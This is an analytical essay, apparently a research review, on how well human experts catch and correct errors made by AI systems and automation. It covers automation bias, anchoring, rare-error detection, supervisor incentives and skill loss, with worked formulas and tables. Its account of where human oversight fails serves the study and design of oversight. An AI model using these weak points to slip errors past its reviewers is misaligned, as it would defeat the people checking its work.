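Some studies give a more favourable picture of experts, including one based on real decisions at a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County in the United States. In August 2016, the county began showing hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The workers decided which calls the county should investigate. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the inputs, so it displayed wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

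The workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even in the highest-risk cases, where they needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation and so did not have full authority. They must have been responding to something else they knew about the case, because a general dislike of the tool would have reduced compliance with right and wrong scores alike. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, whereas the heart-sound participants had little information besides the recording.

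The finding does not show that workers corrected most of the errors. If, hypothetically, they had followed 80% of the right scores and 60% of the wrong ones, they would have told the two apart to some extent but still left most errors in place. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the software should have displayed, not necessarily a wrong prediction about the child.

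Professional knowledge also seems to help people avoid being misled by persuasive explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among laypeople, the explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians did not show this pattern, so results from the general public may overstate how easily a fluent explanation misleads an expert.

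Experts may be more willing to overrule an AI than a colleague. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts graded the same student work with the same recommended grades, but some believed the recommendations came from an AI and others from a human grader. When a recommendation was harsher than the expert's own judgement, experts raised the grade more if they thought it came from an AI. Parker reports that the "grading fairness gap", a measure of this unequal treatment, was 22% larger in the AI group.

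The recommendations were identical, so the label could not have made errors easier to see. It changed how willing experts were to act when they disagreed. More willing experts correct more grades that are too low, but they also raise more grades that were low for good reason, so the result does not show that the experts overruled the right recommendations. It is evidence against the idea that people always defer to machines. The heart-sound participants had reason to defer, because their instructions described a 96% accurate system. A teacher who thinks an essay deserves a better grade has less reason to do so.

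### Overruling advice that was right

Experts who rely on their own judgment can make avoidable errors when the AI is more accurate than they are. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested five cardiologists on 200 heart ultrasound examinations, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case, so they would have missed none if they had followed its flags, but their misdiagnosis rate improved only slightly with its help. Most of their errors were in low-gradient cases, where the pressure difference across the valve is smaller than doctors expect in severe disease, and these errors persisted even when the AI had pointed to the right diagnosis.

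These cardiologists did not trust the AI too much. They may have followed the familiar measurements when the AI's output conflicted with them, a habit that would have protected them from false alarms in a different set of cases. The mammogram readers also rejected correct suggestions and gave wrong ratings in nearly a fifth of cases, although they often followed wrong suggestions too.

### Why team accuracy is a different measure

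Both kinds of mistake lower the accuracy of a human working with an AI. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, human-AI combinations did worse than the human alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

That result is a good reason to doubt that adding a person always improves a system, but it does not measure how often people correct errors. If a human reviews every output, the final accuracy is:

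a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Here, a is the AI's accuracy. The first term represents the correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second represents the wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.

If an AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 90% of its errors but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, the final accuracy is 94.75%, slightly below the AI's own (all values in this paragraph are invented). This pair would count as a failure in the comparison, even though the reviewer's correction rate is far higher than any in the table. If an AI and a human are each right 60% of the time alone, and the human corrects only 30% of the AI's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, the pair is right 69% of the time. That is better than either alone, although most of the AI's errors remain.

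An accurate AI is especially hard for its overseers to match, because it leaves few errors to correct and many right outputs to spoil. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, nine in ten recommendations were right. To match the AI's accuracy, participants would have had to correct wrong recommendations at nine times the rate at which they overrode right ones. If they overrode 10% of the right ones, they would have had to correct 90% of the wrong ones.

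When people are more accurate than the AI, their review can improve on its answers and still be less accurate than their unaided work. In the last block of the trial, the AI was always wrong and the participants' final answers were 58% accurate. That was 58 percentage points better than the AI alone, but worse than people working unaided. Schlicker and colleagues propose both comparisons as possible criteria for successful oversight, and the 58% correction rate meets only the first. A researcher would need to separate the final answers in each of the 106 experiments by whether the AI's advice was right to calculate their correction rates.

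## Why do trained people miss errors they are free to correct?

A missed error looks the same in the records whatever its cause. The overseer may not have been paying attention, may have looked at the case and believed the system, or may have decided that the case wasn't worth more time. Each explanation implies a different way to raise the catch rate, and some experiments can distinguish between them.

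### Attention and time on watch

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes, which would help explain why experts are not immune to either. A pilot who knows how to read a gauge can still miss a problem it shows while looking at another gauge, and an instruction to verify everything does not give the pilot more attention.

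If competition for attention causes people to miss failures, they should catch them again once their other work is taken away. In the 1993 flight simulation, participants who only had to monitor did detect failures very efficiently. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton suggest that attentional capacity shrinks when the workload falls, so an overseer with too little to do would also perform badly. The 1993 result favours the competition account, but the sessions lasted only 30 minutes. A night shift monitoring a machine that almost never fails would be a better test of Young and Stanton's theory.

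Vigilance decline is a fall in detection the longer a person keeps watch. If it explains the missed errors, the catch rate should drop over time even when errors stay equally common and visible, and a break should restore it. Detection did drop after 20 minutes in the 1993 simulation, but time on watch cannot be the whole explanation, because participants whose routine kept changing had been watching for just as long and noticed more failures.

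Tiredness is even less able to explain the heart-sound trial. Among participants who judged each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, final answers got worse over the four blocks but unaided answers did not. Tiredness should have made both worse. But neither experiment lasted a full working day, and vigilance decline may matter more over a long shift.

### Anchoring on the machine's answer

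Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number or answer one has already seen. An anchored overseer looks at the evidence and forms a view, but ends up somewhere between that view and the machine's answer. The pathologists' final estimates typically lay about halfway between their own first figure and the AI's. This fits anchoring better than inattention, because an overseer who has not looked at the evidence can only copy the machine's answer.

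Averaging an expert's estimate with the AI's is a sensible way to reduce error when the two are equally good and independent, and the pathologists' average error did fall. Averaging goes wrong when the expert gives the AI's estimate too much weight. This can happen when both have drawn on the same evidence, so their estimates are not independent.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this second possibility, which economists call correlation neglect. In an invented case, a doctor starts with even odds that a lump is malignant. A blood test favours malignancy by four to one, but the doctor's own examination favours a benign lump by six to one. Together they give odds of four to six, so the doctor correctly leans towards benign. An AI that has seen only the blood test then reports odds of four to one for malignancy, which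 adds no new information. A doctor who treats the report as new evidence multiplies by four again, gets sixteen to six, and wrongly leans towards malignant.

In this theory, the harm depends on how much evidence the human and the AI share, rather than on workload or hours on duty. If the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, people decide better without its advice. The theory builds on experiments in which people neglected such correlations, but it does not establish how often overseers do so in practice.

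People can also rely too little on an AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. The cardiologists who kept their own readings when the AI had correctly flagged severe disease may have made the same mistake. An expert could give the AI too little weight overall and still give it too much when it repeats information the expert has already taken into account.

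### The arithmetic of rare errors

Signal detection theory explains why an overseer who pays full attention and gives the AI's output the right weight will still miss some errors, and will miss a larger share of them when errors are rare.

Suppose we put a number on how wrong each output seems to the overseer. Right outputs score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, and the scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the overseer can tell right outputs from wrong ones. It is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 2. The decision threshold is the score above which the overseer marks an output as wrong. Because the curves overlap, no threshold catches every error without also flagging some right outputs.

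The threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is:

d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(share right × cost of a false alarm) / (share wrong × cost of a miss)]

If half the outputs are wrong and missing an error is as bad as flagging a right output, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1. This is one standard deviation below the average wrong output, so the overseer catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of right outputs. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 and the best threshold rises to 2.47. The average wrong output now falls below the threshold, so the overseer catches only 32% of errors.

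The overseer is as skilled and attentive as before, and raising the threshold was the right decision. Among 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, an overseer using the new threshold misses about 34 errors and raises about 6 false alarms. With the old threshold, the overseer would have missed 8 errors but raised about 151 false alarms.

In most work that needs an overseer, a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If it does ten times as much harm, the best threshold falls to 1.32 and the overseer catches 75% of the errors. At 19 times the harm, the greater harm of a miss exactly offsets the rarity of errors, and the catch rate returns to 84%. The table shows these results and a case in which 1% of outputs are wrong. All values are calculated from the assumed sensitivity of 2.

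| Share of outputs wrong | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Errors caught | Right outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | Equal | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 10 times | 1.32 | 75% | 9% |
| 5% | 19 times | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Equal | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

If the rarity of errors affects only a reviewer's threshold for calling an output wrong, misses should rise and false alarms should fall while sensitivity stays the same. Inattention should instead lower sensitivity, because a reviewer who has barely looked at an output is less able to tell whether it is correct.

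### What happens when people search for rare things

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

That is a large increase, but a person trying to make as few mistakes as possible would have missed even more. If these searchers had also raised false alarms on 7% of the empty images in the first condition, their sensitivity would have been about 2.95, and the formula gives a miss rate of 53% for the rare tools at the threshold that minimizes mistakes. On that assumption, they moved their threshold toward that level but did not reach it.

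*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) tested the prediction about sensitivity. People's thresholds changed with how common targets were, but their sensitivity did not. When targets were rare, people also gave up sooner on images without one. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity affects both how suspicious an item must look before people report it and how long they search. The calculation above leaves out search time. An overseer who stops reading a long report halfway never sees the errors in the second half.

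Some later experiments also support the threshold explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Taylor and colleagues in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, and people often picked the real target. The effect came back when other researchers added a yes-or-no question about the chosen item, so people could find the right item but were reluctant to call it a target.

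Becker and colleagues' own experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They planted extra targets in the task, which made targets seem more common. People then detected more of the real ones while false alarms stayed rare, so they had become better at telling targets from other items, not just readier to report one. Eye tracking indicated that they looked more readily at features of the planted targets. If so, rarity may also make people worse at knowing where to look.

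Haste accounts for some misses too. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, a 2007 paper, found that people could often correct their misses if given the chance, because they had responded too quickly. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed targets more often when they were rare, even with the chance to correct their answers. Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before they answered did not remove this effect either.

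The effect extends beyond students in laboratories to trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare, as Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found in data from a luggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An AI system that makes mistakes fairly often could therefore still make one kind of mistake so rarely that its overseers seldom notice it. The players may also have missed the rarest items because they had less practice recognizing them, rather than because of a high threshold.

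Raising the stakes helps, as the formula predicts. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. Telling radiologists how much a missed cancer matters may therefore change their decisions less than the formula implies.

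Some evidence suggests that rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to widen a category as its members become scarce. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compares this tendency with the prevalence effect. In earlier experiments, people who saw fewer threatening faces began to count ambiguous faces as threatening. Which effect occurs may depend on whether people get feedback on their decisions. This matters for AI oversight because many reviewers never learn whether an output they approved was wrong.

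Searching a picture for a hidden object is also different from checking whether a diagnosis or a paragraph is right. Still, if the prevalence effect carries over, people would catch a smaller share of a reliable system's errors than they did in the experiments with wrong AI advice, where at least a quarter of the advice was wrong. The teaching experts caught 44% of planted errors and flagged 10% of correct scores, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.1. If errors fell from 25% to 5% of the scores, and the experts raised their threshold for flagging a score as far as the formula recommends, they would catch about 4% of the errors. People in search experiments seem to adjust less than that, so the actual rate would probably be higher.

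### Why people check a reliable system less

In all the calculations so far, the overseer examines each output equally carefully. In practice, careful checking takes effort, and people have less reason to make that effort when the system is reliable.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied this problem in 2025 as a contract between an employer and the person who supervises its AI. They found that the pay needed to keep a supervisor vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox (summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). The employer cannot see how hard the supervisor checks, only whether the final output is right, and a good AI's output is nearly always right even if the supervisor does nothing.

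Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. A simple case shows how the mechanism works. Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, and e the supervisor's effort, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the supervisor corrects an error with probability e, that effort costs the supervisor e²/2, and that the employer pays R for each right output. The supervisor's expected gain is:

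R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

This is highest when e = Rp, so the employer must set R at 0.8/p to get a correction probability of 0.8. In these units, R is 4 if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, 16 if 5% of the time and 80 if 1% of the time.

The employer also gains less from human review as the AI becomes more reliable. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, a person who corrects 80% of its errors raises accuracy from 99% to 99.8%. According to Wharton, a rational manager may therefore rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, delay adopting it, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

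More sophisticated payment rules do not solve the problem if they depend only on how often the final outputs are right. Yin and colleagues show this for bonuses based on overall accuracy and for random spot checks. The required pay may grow more slowly than in the simple case, but it still grows without limit as errors become rarer. They avoid this growth by planting errors, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails on its own.

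The model leaves out any motive besides pay and effort. A radiologist also cares about patients, and perhaps about lawsuits, which can make checking worthwhile when pay does not. A hospital therefore does not need to pay 20 times as much when its AI makes a twentieth as many errors. But the temptation to skip a check grows as errors become rarer, and professional concern probably does not grow with it.

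There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with the help of a better or a worse AI. According to that account, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI were more alert and critical. Vigilance decline would explain this difference only if the better AI made people tire faster.

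Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Tiredness and lost skill don't explain this, because they build up gradually and don't change with the confidence of each prediction. People seem to have been deciding which cases deserved their effort. That is a good strategy if the AI's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy, but it makes people more likely to miss the errors that the AI makes with confidence.

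### Losing practice and losing track

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating most of a job can make the remaining part harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operators no longer get daily practice at work they must be ready to do in an emergency. They also have to monitor the system, which is exhausting. Bainbridge concluded that such operators need more training than before.

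The argument covers two separate losses, one of manual skill and one of awareness of the current situation. An operator who has not flown by hand for a year may have forgotten how. Even one who practised yesterday may have lost track of what the machine has been doing for the past hour, and so may not know what the situation requires. More practice would help only with the first problem, and a good briefing only with the second.

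If experts miss errors because they have lost practice, they should also do worse when they work without the AI system. Anchoring and inattention, by contrast, should stop affecting them once they work alone.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) puts the argument into a formula. In its model, experts learn by working through cases in which the AI fails, and their skill fades when they let the AI decide. Skill holds steady only if the share of cases that they work through themselves is at least:

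γ / (φπ + γ)

Here, π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast experts learn from its failures, and γ is how fast skill fades without practice. Assuming learning is twice as fast as fading, experts must work through 50% of cases when the AI fails half the time, but 91% when it fails 5% of the time. The paper similarly calculates that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive input from the AI.

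That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that experts learn nothing from checking a correct output. The paper also shows that if they do learn something, a better AI still requires more practice, unless they learn as much from correct outputs as from failures. But the increase can be quite small. With the same assumed ratio, if experts learn half as much from correct outputs as from failures, the required share rises only from 40% to 49%. A radiologist who reads a normal scan carefully before looking at the AI's answer probably does learn something from it.

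In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the worse AI improved their own skills during the experiment, while those with the better AI did not. This is evidence that a good AI can stop people from learning, which is different from losing a skill they already had. The difference may not matter much for a trainee, since someone who never learns to read a scan alone cannot catch the AI's errors either.

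### Which misses are mistakes?

Overseers miss some errors because their time is limited and checking can take more time than it saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that each uncaught error takes two hours to fix. Checking saves an average of 96 minutes of rework for each wrong output, so it is worth the time only if more than about 10% of outputs are wrong. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, an overseer can sensibly skip the check, but will miss errors that it would have caught. If an uncaught error takes 40 hours to fix instead, checking is worth the time once about one output in 200 is wrong.

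An overseer who skips a check based on accurate figures has not made a mistake, even if the output turns out to be wrong. But some overseers may misjudge the error rate, for example by believing the AI is wrong 1% of the time when it is really wrong 15% of the time, and correct information could fix that mistake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misjudgements of an AI's ability affect how much effort workers put in. The heart-sound participants' early deference was partly due to a similar misjudgement, though it came from the researchers' description of the system.

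The students in the 1999 flight experiment thought the aid failed more often than it did, so overestimating its reliability does not explain their misses. Time pressure is not always to blame either, since the pathologists made as many harmful switches without a countdown as with one. In cases like these, telling people the error rate or giving them a few more seconds would probably have helped little. The cause is more likely where they looked or how they weighed what they saw.

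A choice that is sensible for the overseer can also be bad for everyone else. The supervisor in the pay model makes the best choice given the contract, but the employer's customers receive the errors. Time limits have a similar effect. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. An examiner in that position may be using the hours as well as anyone could. More care over one application would leave less time for the next, so whoever set the hours is responsible for many of those misses.

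## Is there an upper limit on the share of errors an expert can correct?

The claim that human review has an upper limit may mean one of three things. The weakest version is that no overseer corrects every error. A stronger version is that each task, under particular conditions, has its own limit. The strongest is that one limit, say 70% of errors, holds for experts in general. A designer who accepts only the weakest version must plan for missed errors without knowing how many to expect. If the strongest were true, the designer could use the same correction probability, c, in every system.

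All three claims need the condition that overseers keep their false override rate, f, reasonably low. Without it, c has no useful limit, because an overseer in a yes-or-no task can correct every error by reversing every answer.

### What the measured rates rule out

The table collects the rates from the experiments on automation and AI advice.

| Task | Overseers | Share of errors dealt with | What counted as success |
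|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-screening readings by an AI or a colleague | Radiologists | 48% | Final reading right |
| Suggested mammogram ratings | Radiologists, from least to most experienced | 20%, 25%, 46% | Final category right |
| Heart sounds | Physicians and final-year medical students | 58% | Final classification right |
| Scores for teaching videos | People with teaching experience | 44% | Expert disagreed with a planted score |
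| False engine-fire alarm | Professional pilots | Almost none | Engine left running |
| Object in the lane | Drivers | 72% | No collision |
| Flight aid gives no alert | Students | 59%, 69% | Any response to the event |
| Flight aid gives a false instruction | Students | 35%, 46% | Instruction not followed |

Correction rates range from almost zero to 72%. Even excluding the fire alarm case, the professionals' rates range from 20% to 58%. Differences in what counts as a correction explain some of the spread, since disagreeing with a score is easier than finding the right category. But rates also vary widely when the same people do the same task, as the radiologists' rates did for two kinds of benign finding in the breast-screening experiment.

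Each figure is the share of errors that experts corrected, which may be lower than the share they could have corrected. If experts catch 44% of errors, the limit for that task is probably no lower than about 44%, and they might catch far more with more time or a better display. An experiment like this can show that a proposed limit is too low, but it can't establish what the limit is.

All of these results fit the claim that no overseer corrects every error, and a perfect score would not refute it unless the test were very large. An overseer who misses 5% of errors still has about a one in 20 chance of catching all 60 errors in a test. Ruling out a 1% miss rate with the same confidence would take a test with about 300 errors and no misses. The assumption that every overseer will miss something is sensible, but it fits a correction rate of 99.9% as well as one of 20%.

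A single ceiling for all experts is much harder to defend, because it would have to hold for even the easiest tasks. In the 1999 flight experiment, students who worked without the aid caught 97% of the events that the aid failed to announce, and experts would be unlikely to have done worse at so simple a task. If an AI returns a blank page when asked for a diagnosis, nearly every doctor will notice. Someone could still calculate an average for a stated mix of tasks, but it would change with the mix.

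The claim that each task has its own limit has better support, and signal detection theory gives it an exact form. For a given sensitivity (d′, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones) and a maximum tolerable false alarm rate, the highest possible catch rate is:

Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table gives the limit for three levels of sensitivity. The lowest, 1.1, is roughly the teaching experts' sensitivity, and the other two are assumed. All the catch rates are calculated.

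| Sensitivity (d′) | At most 10% false alarms | At most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 43% | 29% | 11% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 96% | 91% | 75% |

An employer who allows few false alarms can therefore unintentionally set a low limit on the share of errors a capable reviewer can catch. This limit depends on the review conditions as well as the reviewer, because better evidence or more time can raise sensitivity. The formula also doesn't account for lapses in attention, so real catch rates will tend to be lower.

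### What the expert could have done alone

Sensitivity is hard to estimate before a system is in use. A simpler guide to c is the expert's competence on the items the AI gets wrong, measured as the share they answer correctly when working alone. If an overseer ignored the AI and always used their own answer, c would equal that share.

An expert's overall accuracy can overstate the share of an AI's errors that the expert can correct. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI is being deceptive or an agent's plan is unsafe. They recruited 416 raters through an online platform and took the most common answer among three raters as a committee's answer. The committees were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet, one of the AI models, was right on 65.3%. But the committees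 were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% of those it got right, as implied by the published shares.

Questions that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too, which explains most of that gap. An estimated correction rate of 62.5% would have been far too high. The raters came from a general pool of people who do AI-related tasks, so the 36.7% figure is not an estimate for experts. The study also used datasets chosen because a screening model scored below 70% on them.

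Some of the raters worked with AI help instead. In one version, they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In another, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. On questions that the assisting model got wrong on its own, committee accuracy was 20.6% with the candidate answers, compared with 36.7% without help, and 21.8% with the divided questions, compared with 36.2% without help. On questions that the model got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the candidate answers and 11.5 points higher with the divided questions than without help.

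These results come close to measuring c, but Shi and colleagues classified the questions by an answer the model gave separately, which may have differed from the one a rater saw. They also caution that the comparisons between conditions don't establish cause. Still, the results are consistent with the heart-sound trial and the 2025 radiography experiment, in which people who had seen a wrong AI answer did worse than they had done alone.

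The benchmark is not a strict bound, because an AI's output can reveal its own error. A legal summary may cite a statute that doesn't exist, or the items in a budget may not add up to the total. A reader who could never have written the summary or the budget can still see that something is wrong. The following formula separates the two routes to a correction:

c = qs + (1 − q)r

Here, q is the benchmark. Of the errors on which the overseer would have been right alone, s (relative self-reliance) is the share on which they keep the right answer after seeing the AI's. Of the remaining errors, r is the share that the overseer corrects because of something in the AI's output.

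Suppose that q is 40% and s is 80%. The overseer then corrects 32% of the errors by sticking to their own right answers. To exceed the benchmark, they must also correct more than about 13% of the errors in cases they would have gotten wrong alone. That is possible, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that seeing the right answer among the candidates is often not enough. When Sonnet's leading answer was wrong and another candidate on the screen was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one in one dataset, and 16% in another.

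Even a reader who spots the invented statute may not know which law applies.

### Why a better AI can lower the benchmark

As an AI improves, it may stop making the errors its overseer could most easily correct. In an invented example, an expert working alone gets 95% of 700 routine cases and 40% of 300 hard cases right. Within each group, the expert is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI has erred. The table shows the benchmark for three possible AIs.

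| | Errors on routine cases | Errors on hard cases | Errors the expert would get right alone | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 140 | 120 | 181 | 70% |
| Better AI, errors mostly on hard cases | 10 | 60 | about 34 | 48% |
| Better AI, errors mostly on routine cases | 60 | 10 | 61 | 87% |

The expert is equally skilled in every row. The benchmark falls from 70% for the early AI to 48% for an AI that fails mostly on hard cases, even though the number of errors also falls, from 260 to 70. If the AI were right on every case the expert gets right, the benchmark would be zero, and the expert could correct an error only after noticing something suspicious in the output.

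The last row shows why the benchmark need not fall. Some systems fail on problems that people find simple, and an overseer can still correct those failures long after the system has become more accurate overall. How many an overseer can correct depends on how much their errors overlap with the system's. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap with a correlation that is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. It was 0.41 between the human committees and a model, and 0.60 between the two models. On those tasks, people's answers could therefore have corrected more of a model's errors than a second model's answers could, even though people and the model shared many errors. The study covered only one set of models and raters, so it can't show how the overlap changes as models improve.

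The subject also matters. In the same data, the committees were relatively often right where the AI was wrong on questions about deception, while on bias and fairness the AI was often right where the committees were wrong. A benchmark measured on one kind of work may therefore not hold for another. When measuring it, an organisation also has to give the experts the same amount of time they will have as overseers. A radiologist may be far more accurate with ten minutes to read a scan alone than with one minute to approve an AI's reading.

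### What safety engineers assume

Nuclear engineers began estimating how often human checkers fail long before AI review. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. They use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability of the human errors among those failures. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published three years before the final edition, describes the method. An analyst estimates how likely each error is, and then how likely it is that nobody will detect or correct it.

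The handbook has separate tables for people who check a colleague's work, people who walk around the plant looking for faults, and people who read displays in the control room. In one table, an inspector's chance of recognising an abnormal item falls from one daily round to the next. Treating these tasks separately resembles the claim that each task has its own limit, but the tables give expected failure rates rather than the best a person could achieve.

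The handbook's error probabilities are also largely judgements. Bell and Swain (1983) explain in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* that most of them are extrapolated from similar tasks performed outside nuclear plants. The range around each value is meant to cover roughly the 5th to the 95th percentile of conditions, but it is based on subjective judgement and is not a statistical confidence interval. Bell and Swain advise analysts to use better data wherever they can find it.

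The values also assume favourable conditions. Unless otherwise stated in a table, the plant is running normally, stress is optimal, and the staff are qualified and have at least six months' experience in their positions. Most of the values are for rule-based actions. Bell and Swain note that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making, which are the errors an overseer is most likely to make when judging an AI's diagnosis or plan. The handbook is therefore a weak basis for estimating c, even if its values for valves and gauges are reliable.

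Swain and Guttmann claim only that their probabilities should be good enough to compare arrangements within a plant and to roughly compare plants. Such estimates can show that one checking procedure is safer than another but still be too uncertain to show that either is safe enough.

The estimates for alarms distinguish between one alarm and several, and between one operator and two. A plant designer who relies on an operator to respond to an alarm needs such an estimate. If the designer assumes that an operator fails to respond properly one time in ten (an invented figure), a fault that triggers the alarm once a year would go without a proper response about once a decade.

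Applying the same figure to someone reviewing an AI's answers would be a mistake. An alarm alerts people that something needs attention, but a reviewer has to notice a wrong diagnosis without that help, and it usually looks like a right one.

### Checks on human work

*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) reviews two-person and independent checks in nuclear power, medicine and other hazardous work. It concludes that confidence in these checks persists despite a lack of evidence that they are effective. It cites a 2012 systematic review by Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, which found too little evidence to support or reject double-checking medicines.

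Watson and Sides are consultants who helped a British nuclear operator review its checking procedures. The operator's records linked a large proportion of human failures to checking. Two-person checks had become superficial, and some staff relied on the other person to find any mistake. Checkers might also hesitate to question someone senior to them. Their account covers only one operator and doesn't report what share of errors checkers caught, but it describes the same behaviour that researchers attribute to reliance on machines.

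In the laboratory experiments on visual search, people working without AI missed 30% of the tools when only 1% of the images contained one. They were looking for objects rather than judging arguments or calculations, so the figure applies no better to checking an AI's written work than the handbook's values do.

The result suggests that removing the AI's influence would not be enough to make a reviewer almost certain to correct an error. The students who did so well without an aid had a clear standard for every gauge and faced an event every few seconds or minutes. Few people who review diagnoses, reports or plans have either advantage.

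### Does checking an analysis mean doing it again?

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in six steps that general-purpose AI makes human review of many tasks incoherent. They use "general-purpose AI" to mean models that will attempt almost any task a user can describe in words. Their preprint, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, has not been peer reviewed. It concerns the police, who are being encouraged to use such models to summarise intelligence, draft reports and help set priorities.

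1. A narrow AI tool does one defined job, such as producing a risk score, with a known accuracy. The human reviewer adds knowledge of the wider situation and does not have to check the tool's working.
2. A general-purpose model writes the analysis that the human would otherwise have written.
3. To identify an error in that analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or derive it independently.
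4. A reviewer who already knows the correct analysis did not need the model's.
5. A reviewer who has to derive it repeats the work that the model was supposed to save.
6. An organisation therefore cannot have both the full saving in labour and meaningful human review.

The contrast with narrow tools overstates how easy those tools are to check. The breast-screening program had one defined job, but the radiologists reviewing it still had to examine the images themselves. Knowing a tool's error rate doesn't let a reviewer identify which outputs are wrong.

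The argument depends mainly on the claim that finding an error requires the correct analysis, which is false for some tasks. For example, a person without a computer may have to try many divisions to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but needs only one multiplication to check the answer 89 × 97.

Formal proofs are a more important case. A mathematician can write a proof in a language so exact that a program can test whether every step follows from the earlier ones. Finding the proof may take years, but checking the steps takes no mathematical insight, so a person who couldn't have found the proof can still be confident that it is valid, as long as the checking program is sound.

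People still have to check that the formal statement means what was intended, since a program will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The program can reject a failed proof, but somebody must then find another or show that none exists. Easy checking can therefore raise the catch rate for invalid steps to nearly 100% while the correction probability stays low. That may be acceptable when rejecting an output is safe, but not when a patient urgently needs a treatment plan.

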